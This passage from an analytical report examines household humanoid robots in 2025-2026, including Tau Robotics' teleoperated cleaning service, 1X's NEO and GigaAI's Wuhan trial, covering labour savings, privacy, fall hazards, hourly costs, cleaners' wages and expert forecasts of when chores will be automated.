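| 1X's NEO, United States | Pre-orders, with first deliveries planned by the end of 2026 | An operator elsewhere, for chores it can't do |
| GigaAI's SeeLight S1, Wuhan | Free trial of 100 robots planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Nobody, according to the company |

Homes are still a very small market for humanoids. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* cites a Barclays estimate that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90 per cent of them in industry. That leaves about 1,500 for all other uses.

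Two other new robots do household tasks but aren't ready-made home helpers. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, which learns tasks and can be customised by its owner. Its maker planned to assemble a second batch of 100 in autumn 2026. Dyna Robotics' Taku loads washing machines and folds towels, but *Meet Taku* (ABC News, 2026) describes it as a workplace robot.

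### Robot cleaners in San Francisco

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, opened its cleaning service to invited customers in late July 2026. According to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, the company had eight humanoid robots and used most of them for development.

This service is easy to count twice in news coverage. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026), a September article for Euronews, covers Tau. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house* (Frandino), an October article for Reuters, covers a San Francisco company that is very probably also Tau.

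Min reports that the robots cleaned more than 50 flats in their first month or so. In November, a reporter from MIT Technology Review learned that Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). That is an average of about 14 a week since the launch. Alex Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that he wants to reach 1,000 a week in the city by 2027, about 70 times that average.

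Visits lasted an hour at first. By December, customers could book visits of up to three hours, usually with two robots, and Tau had expanded to Los Angeles, according to Maxam (2026), *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*.

The robots vacuum, clear clutter, take out rubbish, wipe kitchen counters and scrub toilets. They can also move chairs and laundry baskets that are in the way. Newsroom America reports that they make beds and fold laundry only when a person controls them remotely.

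The MIT Technology Review reporter booked without initially mentioning being a journalist, so the test is better evidence than the company's own videos. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went more smoothly, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

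At the launch, Ken Goldberg told ABC News (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026) that he would be "very surprised" if the robots came close to cleaning a house usefully. The second visit suggests that he underestimated what they could do with a person steering, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about what they could do alone.

Accounts differ on how much the human operator does. Min writes that a trained operator controls each robot. CBS News describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in when it gets stuck, but in the same article Koch says people mostly direct where the robot vacuums and that it doesn't know how to walk upstairs. By November, Weinzierl was saying it could vacuum and mop without human help. Maxam reports that the operator decides when to let the robot work alone and when to take over. None of these accounts gives the share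 of each visit during which nobody is steering the robot, which would be the most useful figure.

### A robot beside a human cleaner

The Chinese service sends a person along with the robot. The robotics company X Square runs the service with the online platform 58.com, according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026). An engineer helped the robot into the flat AFP visited, where it used its cameras to find areas to clean. The human cleaner, Lin, did the kitchen and the windows. She said she used to do everything herself and the robot had "reduced the workload a bit".

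AFP considers such services largely a way for companies to gather data, and a novelty for customers. Lin's remark also suggests that the company could test whether the robot saves labour by timing her in similar flats with and without it. The test would need to include the engineer's time, because saving the cleaner ten minutes doesn't reduce total labour if an engineer spends at least that long with the robot.

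Robots may be very slow at housework in customers' homes. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, cite media reports that robots in housekeeping services took over five minutes to tidy four books and often over ten minutes to fold one garment. Some spilled water when they tried to pick up a mug. The article doesn't name the services, so the figures may not apply to X Square. But at ten minutes each, folding 20 garments would take longer than a three-hour visit. In the laboratory, Midea's folding system, DeMaVLA, took just over two minutes to fold a shirt.

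### NEO and the Wuhan trial

1X, a robotics company founded in Norway, sells its humanoid NEO directly to households and has promised early buyers priority delivery in 2026. In May, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that full production had begun in Hayward, California, and that 1X planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026) gives the factory's capacity as 10,000 robots in its first year, though this doesn't measure how many households have one.

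NEO's website shows it vacuuming, folding laundry and unloading a dishwasher. The Robot Report gives a much shorter list of what it should do from the first day: open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For a chore NEO hasn't been trained to do, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X hadn't specified which functions would be fully autonomous. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. That test is over a year old and the software has presumably improved, but a buyer still can't tell from the advertising which chores need an operator.

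GigaAI makes the most ambitious promises, for its SeeLight S1 robot. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot makes the bed, cooks tomatoes and eggs, cleans the toilet, hangs out the washing, folds it and feeds the fish. The company planned to lend 100 robots to households in Wuhan for free, and more than 2,000 people had sent messages about the trial by June 2026. Shen and Du report that the first 100 had already entered household testing, but they also quote the company's chief scientist saying that trials in real households would open in the third quarter. The June reports are therefore evidence that a trial was planned, but they don't establish that 100 robots were already working in people's homes.

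Shen and Du describe a demonstration in a model flat of about 150 square metres. One robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served it in under eight minutes, and also loaded a dishwasher. A second took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. Doing several laundry steps in a row is more impressive than folding a single shirt. But the robots had trained on site for just under a month, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how they would cope in a stranger's flat.

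### How much labour a remote operator saves

Remote operation moves part of a chore out of the house, and it may also increase the total amount of work.

Suppose a robot takes s times as long as a human cleaner, and an operator has to attend to it for a fraction f of that time. Each hour of ordinary cleaning then requires

s × f hours of human labour

A robot that works at half a person's speed takes two hours to do an hour of cleaning. If it needs constant attention, it uses two hours of labour to replace one. If it needs attention half the time, it saves no labour. If it needs attention 10 per cent of the time, 12 minutes of operating replaces an hour of cleaning.

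An operator who has to watch a single robot throughout a visit can't do anything else, even if the robot never gets stuck, so all of that time counts, not just the time spent steering. Tau assigns a person to each robot, so f is 1, and it admits that its machines are slower than human cleaners. Its service therefore probably uses more human labour than an ordinary cleaner would, even before counting the people who drive the robots to each job.

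To save labour, one operator has to look after several robots. If each robot needs help 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two robots in a group of five will need help at once about 8 per cent of the time. With ten robots, this rises to 26 per cent. A robot making a bed can wait a minute for help, but one holding a full pan may not be able to.

Most of what Tau sells isn't automated, if automation means doing a whole chore without human help. Vacuuming and mopping come closest, but much cheaper robots without arms were already doing those. The service does provide useful evidence about hardware. If a person can clean a bathroom using a robot's cameras and claws, the motors and grippers are good enough for that job, and the main thing missing is a policy that can replace the person.

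### What the cameras record

Tau is collecting the data for such a policy during its visits, and customers can't opt out. Cameras on the robot's head and both wrists record continuously, and depth sensors capture the layout of each room. KTVU reports that the company trains its models on the footage as recorded, without blurring faces. The Gadgeteer (2026) quotes Tau as saying that recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", which suggests that Tau charges less because it gets the footage.

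Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless a customer requests deletion. Even then, the company can't remove a visit from a model already trained on it. Its terms give it a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, even after the customer closes the account. Separate records of what the robot cleaned and what went wrong stay on file for seven years.

The company has set some limits. It disables the microphones, doesn't use facial recognition and doesn't sell personal information. The live video goes only to an operator station inside its own building, though supervisors and support staff can also get access if there is a complaint or a safety problem. Engineers and outside contractors handle the stored data. Customers can put rooms or objects off limits, and the robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless customers allow it in. That default protects privacy, but it also means the robot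 doesn't make beds or clean the toilet, two chores people might most like to hand over.

1X has promised that NEO will never enter certain areas and that faces can be blurred. In Wuhan, GigaAI said it would collect data with users' consent and use it only to improve its product.

Goldberg told CBS News that Tau's cameras might capture unpaid bills on a kitchen table. A human cleaner would see the bills too, but wouldn't normally record them. With better autonomy, a stranger would no longer need to watch live, but a company might still record video because it would want to learn from its robots' mistakes.

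### Why a falling robot is dangerous

A humanoid has to keep moving to stay upright. One can picture it as a weight at height h on top of a thin rod that pivots on the floor. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and does nothing to recover, after t seconds the lean is roughly

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is 9.8 m/s². With the weight 0.8 metres up, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 20 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. The robot has to get a foot underneath itself before then, and Holson told Scientific American that this fast, hard movement is what makes it unsafe. A leg that swings out to prevent a fall can hit whatever is next to it.

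If the robot does fall, its weight is the problem. Alvy (2026), in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*, writes about Emily Kate Genatowski, a historian who lived with a 60-kilogram humanoid for a year. It broke crockery, and no company would insure it. If the centre of such a robot drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases

60 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 410 joules

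which is as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight gains by falling 4.2 metres. Goldberg adds that robots may thrash around while getting up, and that one may pinch a person who tries to lift it. He told CBS News that nobody would want one near a child or a baby.

In *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, Béchard quotes Brooks's advice to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot. If the robot were in the middle of a living room 5 metres square, only the corners would be far enough away. Tau's robots are smaller, at about 1.4 metres tall. If two robots have the same proportions and materials, the energy of a fall grows with the fourth power of height, so a 1.4-metre robot would release about 40 per cent as much as a 1.75-metre one. That makes the smaller robot safer, but its fall could still badly hurt a toddler.

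Tau's technicians watch for people who get too close and can put the robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down on the floor. This is better than cutting the power, which would make a standing robot collapse, but it takes time and relies on the operator. A fault like the one that interrupted the MIT Technology Review visit could disable the operator's controls in an emergency.

Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base. The SeeLight S1 already moves on wheels. A base with its weight low and its wheels far apart stays upright when the power fails, so an emergency stop can simply switch off the motors. The robot's arms can still hit or pinch someone, and it can't climb stairs. But Tau's legged robot also struggled with stairs, so for now a household on one floor would lose little by choosing a wheeled robot.

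Safety standards were written largely for such stable machines. The main international standard for robots that help people at home is ISO 13482, first published in 2014, which covers "mobile servant robots". Manufacturers that follow it must assess and reduce the hazards to people and, where appropriate, to pets and property, but following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In 2025 a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, was being prepared for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Factories can train their staff and keep everyone else away from the machines, but at home a small child or a dog may walk up to one.

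## What an hour of robot housework costs

Even a safe and reliable robot has to compete on cost, either with a paid cleaner or with people who do their own chores for nothing. A fair comparison allows for how long the robot takes to do what a person does in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (P / H + c) × s

Here P is the robot's price, H is the number of hours it works before it wears out, c is the cost of running and supervising it for an hour, and s is how many times slower it is than a person.

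Ignoring c for now, a $20,000 robot that lasts three years and works two hours a day will work 2,190 hours, which comes to $9.13 an hour. If it is five times slower than a person, which is well within the range found in tests, the housework a person does in an hour costs about $46. At eight hours a day, the robot costs only $2.28 an hour, and the same housework costs about $11.

### How much work a home can offer

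The $11 figure holds only if the home has enough for the robot to do. At a fifth of human speed, eight hours of robot time replaces 96 minutes of human work. A couple who do the average American amount of cleaning, laundry and tidying spend about 82 minutes a day on it in total. That would keep the robot busy for most of the eight hours, but only if it could do all of these chores.

Because a home has a limited amount of housework, the robot's speed matters less than the formula suggests. The couple's chores take them about 500 hours a year, or 1,500 over the robot's life. A $20,000 robot that did all of them would cost $13.33 for each of those hours, whether it took twice as long as a person or five times as long, provided it finished each day's work. The range of chores it can do matters more. If it could do only half of them, the cost would double to $26.67 an hour.

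Robot prices differ far more than this. Most of the prices below come from Rivière and Denain, but the Nori A3's comes from Ghoshal and the cost of Tau's robot comes from CBS News. The last column assumes that each robot does all 1,500 hours of the couple's chores, which none can yet do.

| Robot | Price | Purchase cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nori A3 | $1,688 | $1.13 |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | $9.00 |
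| 1X's NEO | $20,000 | $13.33 |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | $40,000 | $26.67 |
| Tau's robot (cost to make) | $50,000 | $33.33 |
| Figure 03 | $130,000 | $86.67 |

A robot that does only one chore can cost a lot for each hour of work it saves, even if its price is low. *Weave as Managed Robotics Service*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot that costs $7,999 or $450 a month. The couple spends about 120 hours a year on laundry. If Isaac 0 did all of it, the subscription would cost about $44 an hour, and buying the robot would cost about $22 an hour over three years. The actual hourly costs are higher because Isaac 0 only folds, so it saves fewer hours.

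### Repairs, breakages and operators

Household humanoids are too new to have much of a repair record, so suppose that repairs, batteries and breakages cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, or $2,000. Breaking 18 dishes a year, at $5 each, would account for only $90 of this, though a robot that fell on a television could do more damage than that. Electricity, at 300 watts and 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds only about 27 cents to an hour's worth of housework.

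A remote operator costs much more. If a robot takes s times as long as a person and needs attention for a share f of that time, the work a person does in an hour takes s × f hours of the operator's time. With a robot that takes five times as long and an operator on $20 an hour, attention for 10 per cent of the time adds $10.

| Cost per human-equivalent hour | Robot works two hours a day | Robot works eight hours a day |
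|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $45.66 | $11.42 |
| Repairs and breakages | $13.70 | $3.42 |
| Operator, 10% of the time | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Total | $69.36 | $24.84 |

Paying an operator for the whole time would raise the totals to about $159 and $115. Speed therefore becomes very important again whenever somebody has to watch the robot, because the longer it takes, the more the operator must be paid.

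The cost of operators limits how much remote help a company can include in a robot's price. In 2025, 1X's NEO needed an operator even for vacuuming, according to Fortune. Two hours of help a day at $20 an hour would cost $14,600 a year, more than twice the roughly $6,000 that 1X charges to lease the robot.

### What people charge to clean

The median American cleaner earned $17.07 an hour in 2025, according to *National Wages* from O*NET OnLine, a government database of occupations. A tenth earned $13.29 or less, and a tenth earned $23.35 or more. The median for all occupations was $24.51, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

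These wage figures come from a survey of employers that leaves out private households and the self-employed, so they describe hotel and agency cleaners better than someone a family pays directly. The National Domestic Workers Alliance's *La Alianza Domestic Worker Surveys* (2026) cover some of the workers left out. Of the Spanish-speaking domestic workers who responded between April and June 2026, 43 per cent earned $14 an hour or less. The respondents include nannies and carers, and they may not be typical because the alliance recruits them through a messaging service.

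Customers generally pay more than a cleaner's wage because the price also covers expenses such as travel, supplies and any agency fee. Cleaners on Care.com advertised an average starting rate of about $21.30 an hour in March 2026, according to the site's *How much does house cleaning cost in every state?*. Taskrabbit's *How Much Does House Cleaning Cost?* (2026) gives an average of $33. Angi's *How Much Does Professional House Cleaning Cost?*, based on more than 90,000 customers, gives a range of $25 to $80.

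A household deciding whether to replace its cleaner with a robot should compare the robot's cost with these prices. A hotel should compare it with the wage plus its other costs of employing a cleaner. On the assumptions above, the robot that works eight hours a day costs about $25 for an hour's worth of work. That would be less than Taskrabbit's average price but more than the typical hotel cleaner's wage.

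### The robot at €26 an hour

Tau launched its San Francisco service at $30 (about €26, according to Min) per robot per hour. By November it was charging $60 for a weekly visit with two robots, or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America. The launch price is $3 below Taskrabbit's $33, but the robots are slower than people. A robot 10 per cent slower than a person would cancel out the saving, and one working at half a person's speed would cost $60 to do the cleaning a person does in an hour.

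Tau also requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. One customer, Tammie Siew, told Min she was happy to wait and read or work if it meant she didn't have to clean the toilet.

Tau's $30 price probably doesn't cover its costs. If each $50,000 robot lasts three years and works four paid hours a day, 250 days a year, its purchase cost is $16.67 per paid hour. Adding $20 for the operator brings the total to $36.67, before repairs or the drive to the customer's home. The Gadgeteer also questions whether Tau can keep the price at $30 while every visit takes up an operator's time. If one operator could look after five robots, the total would fall to $20.67. Tau's chief executive told CBS News that he expects to phase out operators in 2028 or 2029. The current price is partly a bet on that and partly a way to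 pay for training data.

Gatsby, another San Francisco company, charges a price closer to what autonomous cleaning might cost today. Its robot worked alone in a customer's flat for about three hours, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. At $150, that is $50 an hour, without adjusting for the robot's speed.

In China, the cost of the robot may be added to the cost of the cleaner. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* describes a three-hour session in which a robot and a cleaner folded a duvet together, each holding a corner. The company saves on wages only if the robot lets the cleaner leave early or get more done.

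### Low pay and no pay

A robot is worth buying only if it costs less than the labour it replaces, so low pay makes robots harder to sell. If a robot replaces 1,500 hours of work over three years and costs $6,000 to maintain in that time, the most a buyer should pay for it is

1,500 × hourly pay − $6,000

At the median wage of $17.07 this comes to about $19,600, just below NEO's price. At $14 it is $15,000, and at $5, a more realistic wage in many poorer countries, it is $1,500. NEO costs almost as much as the typical American domestic worker earned in 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Domestic workers face poor wages and working conditions* puts those earnings at $20,926, or 44 per cent of what other workers earned.

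Sacra's *Household robots must replace paid hours* compares the cost of leasing NEO with the $10,000 to $12,000 that some households spend on housekeeping each year. These households would break even if the robot let them cancel 50 to 60 per cent of their cleaner's visits.

Most households don't pay for housework, so a robot would save them time but not money. Buying one makes sense only if they value the time enough. The $20,000 robot costs $13.33 for each hour it frees, or $17.33 with repairs. A couple who could hire a cleaner for $33 an hour but choose not to presumably value most of those hours at less than $33, unless they object to having a stranger in the house. They may also value them at less than $17.33.

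Rivière and Denain are more optimistic. They think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with over 90 per cent reliability would sell widely even at around $20,000. People might well pay more to avoid a chore they hate than the time it takes is worth to them. But the person who hates the chore may not control the money. American women do about four times as much laundry as men, and a husband who rarely does laundry has less reason to spend $20,000 on a robot to do it.

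### Why laundries and hotels may come first

A commercial laundry can use a robot for far more of the day than a home can. If a $20,000 robot works 16 hours a day for three years, each hour costs $1.14. At 60 per cent of human speed, which Dyna's arms reached when folding napkins, the amount a person folds in an hour would cost $1.90. With a $100,000 robot, the same amount would cost $9.51. The laundry also pays wages that the robot can replace.

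Supervision is cheaper too, because someone already working in the building can free a jammed towel without travelling or putting on a headset. If the robot needed a $17.07-an-hour worker for 5 per cent of the time, this would add about $1.42 to the cost of an hour's worth of folding. The towels are also much more alike than the contents of a family's laundry basket.

Hotel bedrooms will probably take longer to automate than hotel laundries. A household can let a slow robot work all day while everyone is out, but a hotel has only a few hours between guests. A person who takes half an hour to clean a room can do several in that time, while a robot five times slower would finish only one or two.

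### If AI takes over mental work first

AI could delay the automation of housework if it replaces office workers before robots can clean. Some of those workers would look for manual jobs, and more people competing for cleaning work would tend to lower its pay. In the example above, a fall in the wage from $17.07 to $14 an hour would reduce the most a buyer should pay for a robot from about $19,600 to $15,000.

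Unemployed office workers would also spend less on cleaning. The National Domestic Workers Alliance's *Domestic Worker Job Loss Report* (2026) gives a small example of falling demand and growing competition for work, though immigration enforcement and economic strain were the causes rather than AI. A care worker in Connecticut who had talked to cleaners said house cleaning was the first expense that struggling homeowners cut. One cleaner lost all ten of the homes she cleaned within a year. New workers were also entering the trade and competing for the remaining jobs. In the alliance's later survey, 55 per cent of respondents wanted more hours than they had.

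This effect would be large only if many displaced workers were willing to clean, better jobs were scarce, and cleaners' pay could fall. Where cleaners already earn the legal minimum, extra applicants would mostly raise unemployment, and employers would have no new reason to put off buying robots.

The opposite effect is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written, while a factory worker now produces far more. Factories can therefore afford to raise wages, and orchestras have to raise theirs too or lose their musicians. Concerts get more expensive even though musicians have become no more productive.

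Cleaning a bathroom by hand, like playing a quartet, doesn't get much faster as other work becomes more productive. If AI made the rest of the economy productive enough to raise wages by half, cleaners' median pay would have to rise to about $25.60 an hour to keep up, and the most a buyer should pay for the robot would rise to about $32,400. Richer people might also want more cleaning and value their free time more, which would make robots more attractive even to households that have never hired a cleaner.

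Baumol's argument depends on other employers still wanting the workers. If AI helps an accountant serve three times as many clients, and demand for accounts grows enough, accountancy firms may hire more people and pay them better. If AI does the accounts alone, employers don't have to raise cleaners' pay to stop them leaving for office jobs. The gains would then go mainly to the owners of AI companies and, through lower prices, to their customers. They might spend some of those gains on cleaning, but they would have to spend a great deal to offset the effect on pay of the extra workers looking for jobs.

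Recent pay growth fits Baumol's prediction better, but it isn't a good test. Cleaners' median annual pay rose by 42.9 per cent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5 per cent for the median occupation, according to WageDex, which compiles official wage data. Much of the rise came before office workers had much useful AI. The median was already $13.84 an hour in May 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Baumol's theory also predicts that cleaners' pay will roughly keep pace with other people's, not rise faster, so something else, such as a shortage of workers after the pandemic, probably contributed.

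The two effects could happen one after the other. Office workers might lose their jobs within a few years, while lower prices and new kinds of work might take longer to raise incomes. Cleaners' pay would then fall before it rose, and robots would be competing with people at their cheapest just as the robots were becoming competent.

### Saved time or cleaner homes

All these sums assume that each hour of robot work saves somebody an hour. Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of household technology in the United States, *More Work for Mother* (1983), gives good reasons to doubt this. Appliances made housework less exhausting, but they often replaced the work of husbands, children and servants rather than the housewife's. Gas stoves spared men and boys from chopping wood, but somebody still had to cook. Carrying rugs outside and beating them was a heavy, occasional job, often done by men or hired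 help. Vacuum cleaners replaced it with a lighter job that the housewife did every week.

Standards also rose. With a washing machine at home, families changed their clothes and sheets more often, and many stopped sending their washing to commercial laundries. In 1974, the sociologist Joann Vanek compared American time diaries and found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

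Time spent on housework did eventually fall, at least in the British research that Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite. This doesn't contradict Vanek's figures, which stop in the 1960s and cover only women without paid jobs. Appliances made shorter hours possible, and women had a stronger reason to cut their hours as more of them took jobs and had less time for housework.

Robots might break the pattern Cowan described, but only if they did the whole chore. A washing machine creates more work when people use it more, because somebody has to sort and fold every extra load. If a robot did the sorting and folding too, a family could have clean towels every day without anyone spending longer on laundry. But a robot that only washed and dried would leave someone folding towels every day. A family that dismissed its cleaner to pay for such a robot could end up doing more housework than before, much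 as Cowan's housewives did when they lost their servants.

Standards for housework are likely to rise, because once a household owns a robot, an extra hour of its work costs little more than electricity and wear. Tau's chief executive similarly thinks cheaper cleaning could increase demand rather than simply replace cleaners, and he is aiming partly at people who rarely or never hired one, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*.

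This raises the cost of each hour saved. Suppose the couple's robot does 500 hours' worth of housework a year, but they would have done only 300 of those hours themselves, because without it they wouldn't iron pillowcases or mop every evening. The purchase price works out at $22.22 for each hour they gain, instead of $13.33. They also get a cleaner home, which may be worth paying for but doesn't give them more free time.

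## Forecasts of when chores will be automated

No robot can yet do all of a couple's chores at any price, so the hourly cost of one is still hypothetical. For more than twenty years, people have tried to predict when machines will take over such work, and they have disagreed even about whether cleaning will be automated early or late.

### Where cleaners come in the rankings

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane shaped the debate about automation with *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They defined routine tasks as those a computer could do by following explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Cleaning was one of their examples of a non-routine manual task, because nobody can write down rules for cleaning every room. They expected computers to have little effect on it.

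Ten years later, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne ranked 702 American occupations in *The Future of Employment* (2013). According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, a group of machine-learning researchers read the job descriptions and labelled 37 occupations as fully automatable and 33 as not automatable. An algorithm then used these labels to estimate each of the other 632 occupations' probability of being automated. Housekeeping cleaners scored 69 per cent and laundry and dry-cleaning workers 71 per cent. Frey and Osborne counted anything above 70 per cent as high risk, so their famous estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk included laundry workers but not housekeepers.

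More recent rankings measure exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a given technology could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. Mathematicians were among the most exposed occupations, while dishwashers and short-order cooks had no exposed tasks. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) looked at how people used Microsoft's chatbot. Housekeeping cleaners and dishwashers were among the 40 occupations where the chatbot was least applicable.

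| Ranking | What it asked | Result for cleaning or washing up |
|---|---|---|
| Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003 | Can a computer do the task by following explicit rules? | Little effect expected |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Could machines do the whole job in perhaps a decade or two? | 69% for housekeepers |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Would a language model halve the time a task takes? | No exposed tasks for dishwashers |
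| Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025 | Do people use a chatbot for this kind of work? | Near the bottom |

Frey and Osborne rated cleaners as fairly likely to be automated, while newer measures rate them as barely exposed, mainly because researchers changed what they were measuring. Frey and Osborne considered robots as well as software, and by 2013 machine learning could handle some tasks that nobody had managed to write rules for. The newer measures leave robots out, so a person who washes dishes for a living would still have no exposed tasks even if a perfect dishwashing robot went on sale. A high score is equally easy to misread, because a language model that halves the time a task takes may make a worker more productive without replacing anyone.

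These rankings are therefore weak evidence that housework will be automated last. The exposure scores show that language models alone won't automate housework, which few people doubted. Frey and Osborne addressed the right question, but their scores depend on 70 quick judgements, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that many later studies reused the same labels, along with any mistakes in them.

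### Sixty-five experts on 17 household tasks

None of these studies covered unpaid work, so Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan about 17 domestic tasks between September 2020 and June 2021. The experts included academics, corporate researchers, and people who worked on the business side, in fields such as venture capital. For each task, they estimated how much of the time people currently spend on it could be automated in five years and in ten.

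The researchers used the Delphi method, which is meant to let experts learn from each other without the most senior person dominating the discussion. Each expert first answered alone. The researchers then invited those with the highest and lowest estimates for each task to explain their reasoning, and gave the whole panel the anonymous explanations and a summary of the answers. Everyone could then revise their own estimates, and 57 of the 65 experts changed at least one. The average standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell from 28 to 24 percentage points, so a lot of disagreement remained.

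| Task | Time automatable in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Other shopping | 39% | 50% |
| Washing dishes | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
| Household and car maintenance | 25% | 36% |
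| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Pet care | 21% | 32% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Escorting a child | 14% | 24% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

Across all 17 tasks, the average forecast was 27 per cent in five years and 39 per cent in ten. The experts expected much more automation of housework (44 per cent in ten years) than of care (28 per cent), and the three lowest figures were for looking after children. The housework average includes shopping and using services, which people can often do online and need little or no dexterity. Without them, the housework average falls to 40 per cent, still well above the figure for care.

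The average American spends 39 minutes a day on interior cleaning, laundry and clearing up the kitchen. If the ten-year estimates are right and apply to that time, machines could take over about 18 of those minutes by around 2031.

Cleaning scored less than three points above ironing and folding, which is odd because robot vacuums were already common by 2020, while no household machine could fold clothes from a heap. The experts may have been giving a general impression of housework more than judging each chore separately.

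The experts also had trouble separating what machines could do from what people would accept. They were asked to consider only technical feasibility, but most of their explanations for the low care figures were about other things, such as privacy and the effect on a child's development. One expert called childcare "the very last thing society will ever accept as suitable for automated services". On that view, childcare could remain human work long after robots become good at it.

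The experts disagreed about how much of the time spent on these tasks could be automated in ten years. Averaged over all the tasks, their individual forecasts ranged from 9 to 72 per cent.

| Average ten-year estimate | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 38.0% | 37.5% |
| Men | 45.6% | 35.3% |

British experts were more optimistic than Japanese ones, at 42 per cent compared with 36. Lehdonvirta and colleagues link this to British public debate, which has long associated technology with replacing workers. They find the Japanese men's pessimism interesting because men are usually more optimistic than women about technology. Working-age men in Japan do 18 per cent as much domestic work as women do, compared with 56 per cent in Britain. Some Japanese men justified their low estimates by saying that high prices would leave little demand. A Japanese woman disagreed, pointing out that people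 already pay extra for good vacuum cleaners and rice cookers.

Experience could plausibly shape forecasts in this way, but the gap between Japanese men and women was only about two points, which could easily be chance with 65 people divided into four groups. The difference between professions may be more useful. Experts from company laboratories and start-ups, who were closest to building the machines, gave the lowest average, 35 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for academics and 42 per cent for business people.

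The dates for the five-year estimates have now passed. The experts expected 31 per cent of the time spent on ironing and folding to be automatable by late 2025 or the first half of 2026. This looks reasonable as an estimate of what was feasible, since robots could by then fold T-shirts, shorts and towels, which make up a fair part of many baskets. That evidence does not cover ironing, however, and very few households had a machine that saved them any of the time spent on either task.

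### When would a robot fold like a shop assistant?

Surveys of AI researchers have produced laundry forecasts that are easier to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. One of its 32 tasks was "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Thirty people answered that question, and their combined forecast gave the task an even chance of being feasible within 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022.

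*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that reused the laundry-folding milestone but asked when somebody would achieve it and make it public. The 36 people who answered gave a 50% chance of this happening by about the beginning of 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that used the milestone's original wording. About 250 researchers answered for each task, and they expected laundry folding to be feasible within ten years.

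In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the results of another survey, held in 2022, with those from 2016. The table shows the laundry forecasts beside forecasts for routinely coming up with and proving theorems that would merit publication in a top mathematics journal.

| Survey | Fold laundry | Prove publishable theorems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2019 | 2026 | 2042 to 2044 |
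| 2022 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 2023 | By 2033 | 2045 |

The dates are less precise than they look because they depend on how researchers combined the survey answers. Alexander's figures for 2022 are medians, while the other surveys fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 laundry answers, they got early 2022 with one way of combining them and early 2024 with another.

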